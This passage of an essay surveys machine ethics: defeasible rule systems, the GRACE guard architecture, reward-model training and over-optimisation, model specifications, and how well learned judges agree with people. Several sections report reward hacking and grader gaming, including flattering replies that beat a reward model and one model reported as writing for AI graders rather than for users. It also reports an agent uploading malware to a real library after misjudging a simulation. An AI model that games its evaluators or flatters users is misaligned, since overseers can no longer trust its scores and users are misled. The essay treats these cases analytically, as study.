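- Priority: the emergency rule outranks the promise rule.

Maher, in *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, spells out what counts as a proof in defeasible logic. To test the conclusion "Maya must not attend", a program takes these steps:

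1. It looks for a rule with this conclusion whose condition holds. The emergency rule qualifies, because there is an emergency.
2. It checks that nothing proves the opposite beyond dispute. Defeasible logic also allows strict rules, which have no exceptions, but this example has none.
3. It lists the rules for the opposite conclusion whose conditions hold. The promise rule is one, because Maya promised.
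4. It checks that a stronger rule answers each of these. The emergency rule outranks the promise rule, so Maya must not attend.

If the program tests "Maya must attend" instead, the test fails at step 4 because no rule outranks the emergency rule. If nobody had collapsed, at step 3 the program would find no rule opposing the promise rule, and it would conclude that Maya must attend. A new fact can therefore cancel a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

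Without the priority, both tests fail at step 4. The program still finishes, but it finds neither a duty to attend nor a duty to stay away. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar example, in which vehicles must not enter a park but must enter it in an emergency. If neither rule has priority, entering and staying out are both "weakly permitted", which means only that the rules don't establish a duty to do the opposite. A strong permission needs a rule that grants it. Maya's permission to attend is weak and shouldn't reassure her much, because it exists only where two duties cancelled out.

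The wording of the rules matters because the program detects a clash only between exact opposites. If the emergency rule ended in "must help" instead of "must not attend", the program would conclude that Maya must both attend and help, and the priority would have no effect. Governatori and colleagues also allow a rule to include a fallback, such as "attend, or failing that, apologise". The fallback applies only if the duty to attend holds and Maya breaks it. In the emergency she has no such duty, so she owes no apology. Many people would think she owes the others at least an explanation, but that would require a separate rule.

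### Why the answer comes quickly

Maher proved that a program can find everything that follows from a set of propositional defeasible rules in time proportional to the length of the rules. Governatori and colleagues proved the same for a version that includes obligations and permissions. Whenever their program settles a statement, it deletes that statement from the conditions of other rules, or deletes the rules that can no longer apply. It can delete each symbol only once, so doubling the length of the rules at most about doubles the work.

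The guarantee applies to rules without general terms such as "everyone" or "any meeting". A program can replace a general rule with all its instances, but there may be many of them. For example, a rule covering a promise by any of 100 employees to any of the 100 to attend any of 50 meetings has 500,000 instances. *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) presents a defeasible logic that takes linear time for propositional rules but exponential time for arbitrary ones. For full first-order defeasible logic, Maher reports only that the conclusions are semi-decidable.

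### Rules around a learned agent

Designers also use rules like these to constrain systems that choose their actions by other means. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes "robot laws" for a planning system in defeasible deontic logic. It calls an agent "social" if its obligations override its intentions, and "deviant" if the reverse is true.

GRACE, a design from January 2026, puts rules around an AI agent of almost any kind. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, divide the system into three parts:

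- The Moral Module picks out the facts that count as reasons, applies its rules and priorities to them, and lists the permitted types of action.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, such as a language model, which chooses a specific action of a permitted type that serves its task.
- The Guard checks that action and blocks it if it doesn't fit the list.

One example is an imaginary therapy chatbot with two rules, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, with the second taking priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, and they haven't expressed a wish, so only the privacy rule applies. The chatbot can't send help without revealing the location, so it does nothing.

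A Moral Advisor, who could be one person or a committee, then corrects the chatbot, stating that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The Moral Module adds this as a harm rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, which was the only rule that had applied.

Next time, the patient adds a request not to intervene. The harm rule now clashes with the wishes rule, and neither has priority. Maher's logic would draw no conclusion here. GRACE builds on default logic, in which either of two clashing rules may apply, so the Moral Module permits the chatbot to report the risk or to respect the wish. The language model decides. If it chooses to make a call, the Guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service. The rules have left the most serious decision in the example to the component they were supposed to constrain, at least until the Moral Advisor adds a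 priority. (Default logic also has no known tractable method in general, even for quite simple rules, so GRACE doesn't automatically inherit Maher's speed. With three rules this hardly matters.)

Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept programs but report no test results for GRACE, and plan to evaluate a full version later. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) reports results for a precursor tested in a simple simulation. A robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It might push someone off the bridge, and someone else might fall into the water and drown. A judge taught the robot not to push people and to rescue them, with rescue taking priority. Dargasz compared it with a robot that had learned from numerical rewards alone.

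| In 1,000 runs | Robot with rules | Robot with rewards only |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Runs with a rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed | 44 | 0 |

The robot with rules pushed people only when its two duties clashed, exactly as the judge had taught it. The other robot had learned that it could wait one step for the person on the bridge to move and still reach the swimmer in time. (It had also learned where people fell in, and went there to wait for them, which would be useless anywhere else.)

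Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge didn't know how long a swimmer would last. That is a fair defence of the judge, but 44 people still went into the water when a short wait would probably have been enough. A fixed ranking also ignores changes in the odds. In a variant that always began with the clash, the robot rescued the swimmer in 761 of 1,000 runs when the chance of drowning was 10% per step, and in 413 when it was 30%. It knocked the other person off the bridge in about 450 runs at both rates. The judge in all these tests was a program with fixed rules, so the tests don't show how well people would teach such a robot.

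### When the rules are silent

A rule-based system can keep a record of which rules applied, so it can distinguish a clear verdict from a clash and from a case that no rule covers. The hospital could use this to decide when to involve a person:

| Situation | What the system does |
|---|---|
| One verdict wins | Follows it |
| Rules clash and neither has priority | Asks the ward manager |
| No rule applies | Asks the ward manager |
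| The manager hasn't answered by the deadline | Withholds the diagnosis and tells the relative whom to call |

Processing propositional rules takes a predictable time, so the deadline is mainly needed for the manager. Withholding the diagnosis is a sensible default in most cases because the hospital can disclose it later but can't take a disclosure back. But doing nothing isn't always safe, as the therapy chatbot's first response showed. A chatbot like that needs a different default, such as alerting the doctor on duty, and somebody has to choose it before an emergency.

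Referral works only if it is fairly rare. If the hospital gets 400 requests a day, the rules fail to settle 5% of them, and each referral takes six minutes, the manager spends two hours a day on referrals. If the rules fail to settle half, referrals take 20 hours a day.

### Who decides what counts as an emergency

Maya's program takes it as given that there is an emergency. If her colleague has chest pain and insists it is only indigestion, she can't use the rules to decide whether that is an emergency. Most of the moral difficulty may lie in this decision, which the proof of linear time doesn't cover. The robot guard at the railway has the same problem, because its rule is simple but no program can always check whether the rule's condition is met.

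The meaning of a rule's conclusion can be as uncertain as the meaning of its condition. Dargasz's judge and robot had the same rules in the same order, but the robot didn't always act as the judge expected. The judge took "don't push anyone" to mean that the robot should stay off the bridge while someone was on it. The robot had learned only to avoid the push itself, so it walked right up to people. The judge also expected it to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but it went to the nearest person.

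A rule-based system gives no verdict on anything outside its vocabulary. If a care robot has rules only about privacy and attendance, no rule forbids it from mocking a patient, so mocking is weakly permitted. Its designers could forbid whatever the rules don't explicitly permit, but then it couldn't open a window until someone wrote a rule permitting it. If McDowell is right that no set of rules captures a good person's judgement, adding rules will never fully fix this.

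Defenders can accept all this and reply that an institution often needs a limited answer that people can inspect. Jahn and colleagues argue that when one neural network mixes moral constraints with the goals of its task, the people it affects have nothing specific to challenge. With explicit rules, a relative whom the hospital turns away can find out that the confidentiality rule applied and that no consent was on file, and can dispute either point. If the hospital changes the rule, it can rerun last year's requests to see which verdicts would change. This argument is strong when the facts are easy to check, such as whether a form was signed. It is weaker when a neural network has decided that a message doesn't describe an emergency, because the relative can then inspect every rule and still not learn why the emergency rule didn't apply.

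## Learned judges and written guidance

A learned judge is a model trained on human verdicts or written principles to score or classify conduct, such as a neural network that decides whether a message describes an emergency. AI developers now use learned judges for much broader questions, such as which of two replies to a grieving user is better. Unlike a rule-based system, a learned judge scores every text it receives, however strange. It can do this because its designers have replaced the question "What is right?" with something like "Which of these would the people who supplied the examples prefer?"

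### From comparisons to a score

Paul Christiano, who proposed the hypothetical person with an unlimited computer, also helped to develop the usual way of training such a judge, in 2017. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes two replies to the same request.
2. A person picks the better one.
3. After thousands of such choices, engineers train a second network, the reward model, to give each reply a score. Training adjusts the network until the replies that people picked usually score higher.
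4. The language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Two options with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

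A trained reward model always finishes its calculation. If it has eight billion internal numbers, scoring a text of 1,000 words and word fragments takes about 16 trillion operations, or about a sixth of a second on a chip that performs 100 trillion per second. Nobody has to define goodness or simulate centuries of reflection. The replacement question is therefore computable, and the remaining doubts are about how accurate the answers are and what they measure.

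Giving each option a single score already loses some of what people said. For example, the majorities among the foundation's nine board members formed a cycle. If the members compare the projects in pairs, the clinic wins 10 of its 18 votes, the road wins 10 and the school wins 7. The formula therefore fits best when the clinic and the road have the same score, although six of the nine members prefer the clinic to the road.

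The formula also uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change its predictions. A model can therefore learn from comparisons that one disclosure is better than another, but not whether either is permitted. To get a yes-or-no verdict, a hospital has to choose the passing score itself.

### Training against the judge

Like the AI that compared a million plans, a system that searches hard for high scores can go wrong even if its judge is nearly always right. Suppose an assistant writes several replies and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. The quality of most replies is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model gives each of them a score equal to its quality. But one reply in a thousand is worthless and scores above 1, perhaps because it flatters the user.

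| Replies to choose from | Expected quality of the reply sent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 |

The score of the chosen reply rises all the way down the table. Its quality rises at first, because a larger set of replies includes better ones. Quality then collapses, because a large enough set almost certainly includes a flattering reply.

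Researchers call this over-optimisation. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2022, using a large reward model as a stand-in for human raters and training smaller models to imitate it. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. A common precaution is to penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which limits the optimisation but doesn't correct the judge's errors.

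*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) paired experiment proposals reconstructed from published machine learning papers with copies that each contained one methodological flaw. Models judged which proposal was sounder in each of 1,858 pairs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in 77.9% of them. When models erred, they tended to pick flawed designs that looked more specific, transparent or conventional. If a developer used such a judge to train an AI research assistant, the assistant could raise its score by adding specific-looking detail without fixing the flaw.

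Something like this may already be happening. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is an impression from the model's first days, not a measurement. We would expect over-optimisation to produce this pattern, but his report doesn't establish that it is the cause.

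### Guidance that leaves room for judgement

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its public Model Spec. OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026 because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

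These values can conflict, and the Spec doesn't assign them numbers. It has a chain of command in which OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within what the developers allow.

The Spec takes a position on how far a machine should act on what people would want if they thought longer, which was also a problem for the proposals for idealised reflection. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz quotes its warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. If Yudkowsky's Fred asks for box A when the diamond is in box B, the model would tell him where the diamond is and then give him whichever box he asks for.

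People also change their minds, so the Spec needs a rule for which of their wishes counts. If a user tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake, the model should check first, then order the cake if the user still wants it. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly. Following the user's latest instruction, as the Spec recommends, is far easier than computing what they would want after idealised reflection, but it isn't obviously wiser.

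Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution. The version it published in January 2026 is 84 pages long, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) stresses that the document explains the reasons behind its intentions. The constitution includes some "hard constraints", but Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it uses words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude, which learned from human text, to draw on human concepts by default when reasoning.

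McDowell argued that nobody can write a code from which a good person's verdicts follow mechanically, and neither company has tried to. A constitution that calls for "genuine care" relies on a reader who already has some idea of what care is, much as parents rely on a child having some idea of kindness when they explain why an action was kind. McDowell's argument is therefore not an objection to writing such guidance. The difficulty is instead whether the model understands the words as people do and acts on them.

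Another model often judges whether a model's replies follow the written guidance. OpenAI uses a grader model to decide whether replies comply with its Model Spec, and gives the grader a short note on the main issue in each test case. In one case, the note is that the ideal response is a single haiku and nothing else. OpenAI found that these notes made the grading more accurate, although in theory the Spec should be enough without them. So people still supply part of the interpretation case by case.

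Neither company's models always follow the guidance. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said at an event covered by the Harvard Gazette that he wouldn't claim Claude follows the constitution 100% of the time. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. Like the robot guard's misreading of the railway software, this was a mistake about a fact. To address this kind of error, OpenAI's revised Spec instructs models to treat side effects as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when a task looks like a simulation.

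Another question is whose values the documents contain. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared the Spec with the views of more than 1,000 people around the world, who largely agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on and adopted some changes.

### Weighing several moral theories

A designer who doesn't want to choose one moral theory can assign a weight to each of several. These weights, which philosophers call moral credences, can represent one person's confidence in each theory or the share of a population that supports it. The system scores each available action under every theory and takes the action with the highest weighted average.

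In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that the weights should depend on the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save only one of two rooms. One contains insulin that many patients will need if a military blockade continues, and the other contains an unconscious patient. The robot would save the insulin under a utilitarian calculation, but the patient under a rule that prioritises people in immediate danger.

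| | Score, left room | Score, right room | Initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Duty to rescue | 0 | 3 | 0.4 |

The robot has little time or computing power, so its forecast about the blockade is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore limit utilitarianism's weight for the left room to 0.1 and rescale the two weights to add up to 1, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The left room then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The right room keeps its weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient.

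With these numbers, the adjustment doesn't change the choice, since the robot would have chosen the right room anyway, by 1.2 to 0.6. If the duty to rescue scored only 1, the robot would save the insulin with the original weights, by 0.6 to 0.4, and the patient with the adjusted ones, by 0.4 to 0.2. So the choice can depend on whether breaking a duty counts for one unit of welfare or three, and Szabo and Modgil leave open how to assign such scores.

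Letting the weights differ between actions also has a surprising effect. In a second version, the robot consults ordinary utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism, in which an agent follows rules in familiar situations and calculates consequences in new ones.

| | Left room: score (weight) | Right room: score (weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary utilitarianism | 1 (0.6) | 0 (0.13) |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 (0.4) | 3 (0.87) |
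| Weighted average | 2.2 | 2.61 |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the robot chooses the right one. This violates unanimity, one of Arrow's conditions. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can do this. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They conclude that unanimity is less compelling than it looks when context matters.

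The example gives a reason to doubt the method instead. The right room wins because the robot gives less weight there to ordinary utilitarianism, which gave that room the lowest score. The outcome also depends on where each theory's scale has its zero. If ordinary utilitarianism scored the rooms 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, the left room would still be ahead by one point on that theory, but the averages would be 8.2 and 3.91 and the robot would go left. Using the same weights for both rooms avoids both problems, because each theory scores the left room one point higher, and so does any average of the two.

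### Asking and abstaining

When the theories disagree or there is little evidence, a system can ask a person instead of choosing the verdict with the highest score. The more harm a mistake would do, the more readily it should ask. If a wrong verdict about a disclosure does as much harm as 20 unnecessary questions to the ward manager, the hospital's system should decide alone only when its chance of being wrong is below 5%.

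The Model Spec has cases of this kind. In one that Mowshowitz quotes, a user asks for chicken pad thai, and the model finds an old order in which the user mentioned a severe peanut allergy. Before ordering, the model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ignoring the allergy could be dangerous, and sharing medical information without permission would breach the user's privacy, but asking takes only a few seconds. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples are so easy that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and it's hard to think of anyone who would argue against asking in this one.

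A learned judge always returns a number, so its designers need a separate, accurate estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. If the hospital's system is wrong in 15% of the cases where it reports a 3% risk of error, it will decide many requests that it should have referred.

A judge also needs to abstain on the cases it would get wrong. A judge that is right 90% of the time and abstains at random on a tenth of cases is still right in only 90% of the rest. If it abstained on exactly the cases it would get wrong, it would be right in all the others. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human rights, one of the four model judges, Fanar, gave no verdict on about a third of 3,356 answers because a safety filter rejected the requests before the model could judge them. Nothing suggests that these were the answers it would have misjudged.

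### How often models agree with people

Several tests from 2026 compare models' verdicts with people's. In *MME-Safety* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the severity of harm in safety test items, and 35 annotators rated 20 random samples each. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) had native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese compare pairs of answers, about 100 in each language. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) checked model judges against human labels of whether an answer was misaligned. In *LigBench* (2026), AI researchers chose between 100 pairs of research ideas.

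Some of these tests report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Two judges who each approve 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, so their kappa is 0. If they agreed 91% of the time, halfway between 82% and 100%, their kappa would be 0.5.

| Test | Task | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *MME-Safety* | Rate how severe a harm is | 94% (kappa 0.90) |
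| *Who Pays More for Safety?* | Pick the more helpful answer | 88–93% if neither calls a tie (kappa 0.63–0.66 with ties) |
| *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* | Decide whether an answer is misaligned | Kappa about 0.75 |
| *LigBench* | Pick the better research idea | 71–79% |

Some of the highest figures leave out the difficult cases, where moral judgement is most useful. *MME-Safety* compares the model with the annotators' majority verdict, which hides their disagreements. *Who Pays More for Safety?* gets 88–93% only by dropping every comparison that the model or the person called a tie. *UDHRBench* likewise excludes answers that people labelled "partially aligned" from its main experiments and analyses them separately.

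Models also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the two judges' kappa with each other was 0.80. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) found a much larger gap when models assessed the work of a coding agent. Kappa was 0.84 between models but 0.52 between the models and a human annotator on whether the agent's conclusions were relevant to its task. There was only one annotator, so some of that gap may reflect the annotator's own quirks. Still, a hospital that referred a case to the manager only when two model judges disagreed would miss the mistakes that both judges make.

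Judging research proposals resembles moral judgement in that experts rely on a sense of quality they can't fully write down. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only the labels the researchers were strongly confident about. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time.

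A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% on 92 pairs 95% of the time, and even the best model's score is only at the upper edge of that range. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If they didn't, the test may measure first impressions.

### When agreement is evidence of being right

Suppose raters give the right verdict in 80% of yes-or-no cases, and a learned judge agrees with them in 90%. The judge could be right in anywhere from 70% to 90% of cases, depending on whether it disagrees with the raters where they are right or where they are wrong. A judge that was always right would agree with the raters in only 80% of cases, so it would score lower than the first judge on any test that measures agreement with them.

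Agreement is therefore good evidence when the people a judge learns from are usually right and the judge is clearly worse than they are, as in *TASTE*. It becomes poor evidence once the judge is about as good as they are, and it is no evidence where a whole society is mistaken. Most free people in some ancient cities would have approved of slavery, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would have agreed with them closely.

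If the judge is only supposed to report what people value, not what is right, then its agreement with people comes much closer to a direct measure of its accuracy. But the developer still has to say what a value is and whose values count, and researchers rarely do. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. They also found that 82% used preferences as a proxy for values and 91% didn't identify whose values they meant. Only 29 papers gave the number of people who had rated the models' answers.

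The percentages are less reliable than they look. Two readers assessed each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined value, with a kappa of only 0.22. Smart and colleagues also found the papers by searching for work that cited four influential papers connected with learning from human preferences, so it isn't surprising that preferences turned up so often. The sample also ends in 2024. But McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion from 172 papers that they found mainly through a database search. Those papers' definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

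Some evidence of accuracy doesn't rest on agreement. *Tampered ML* deliberately adds a flaw to one proposal in each pair, so the worse one is known without a vote, although a human check suggests that only about 86% of the pairs are valid. A hospital could do the same for clear breaches, for instance by adding a forged consent form to an otherwise proper request. To do this for a contested case, it would first have to decide who was right.

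Ebadian and colleagues also showed the models each pair in both orders, and found that the order often affected the answer. A judge that picks the proposal shown first both times must be wrong once, and we can detect that error without knowing which proposal is better. The hospital could test its system in the same way, by changing details that shouldn't matter, such as the patient's name or the order of the facts. But this test catches only inconsistency, so a judge that always sided with the richer family would pass.
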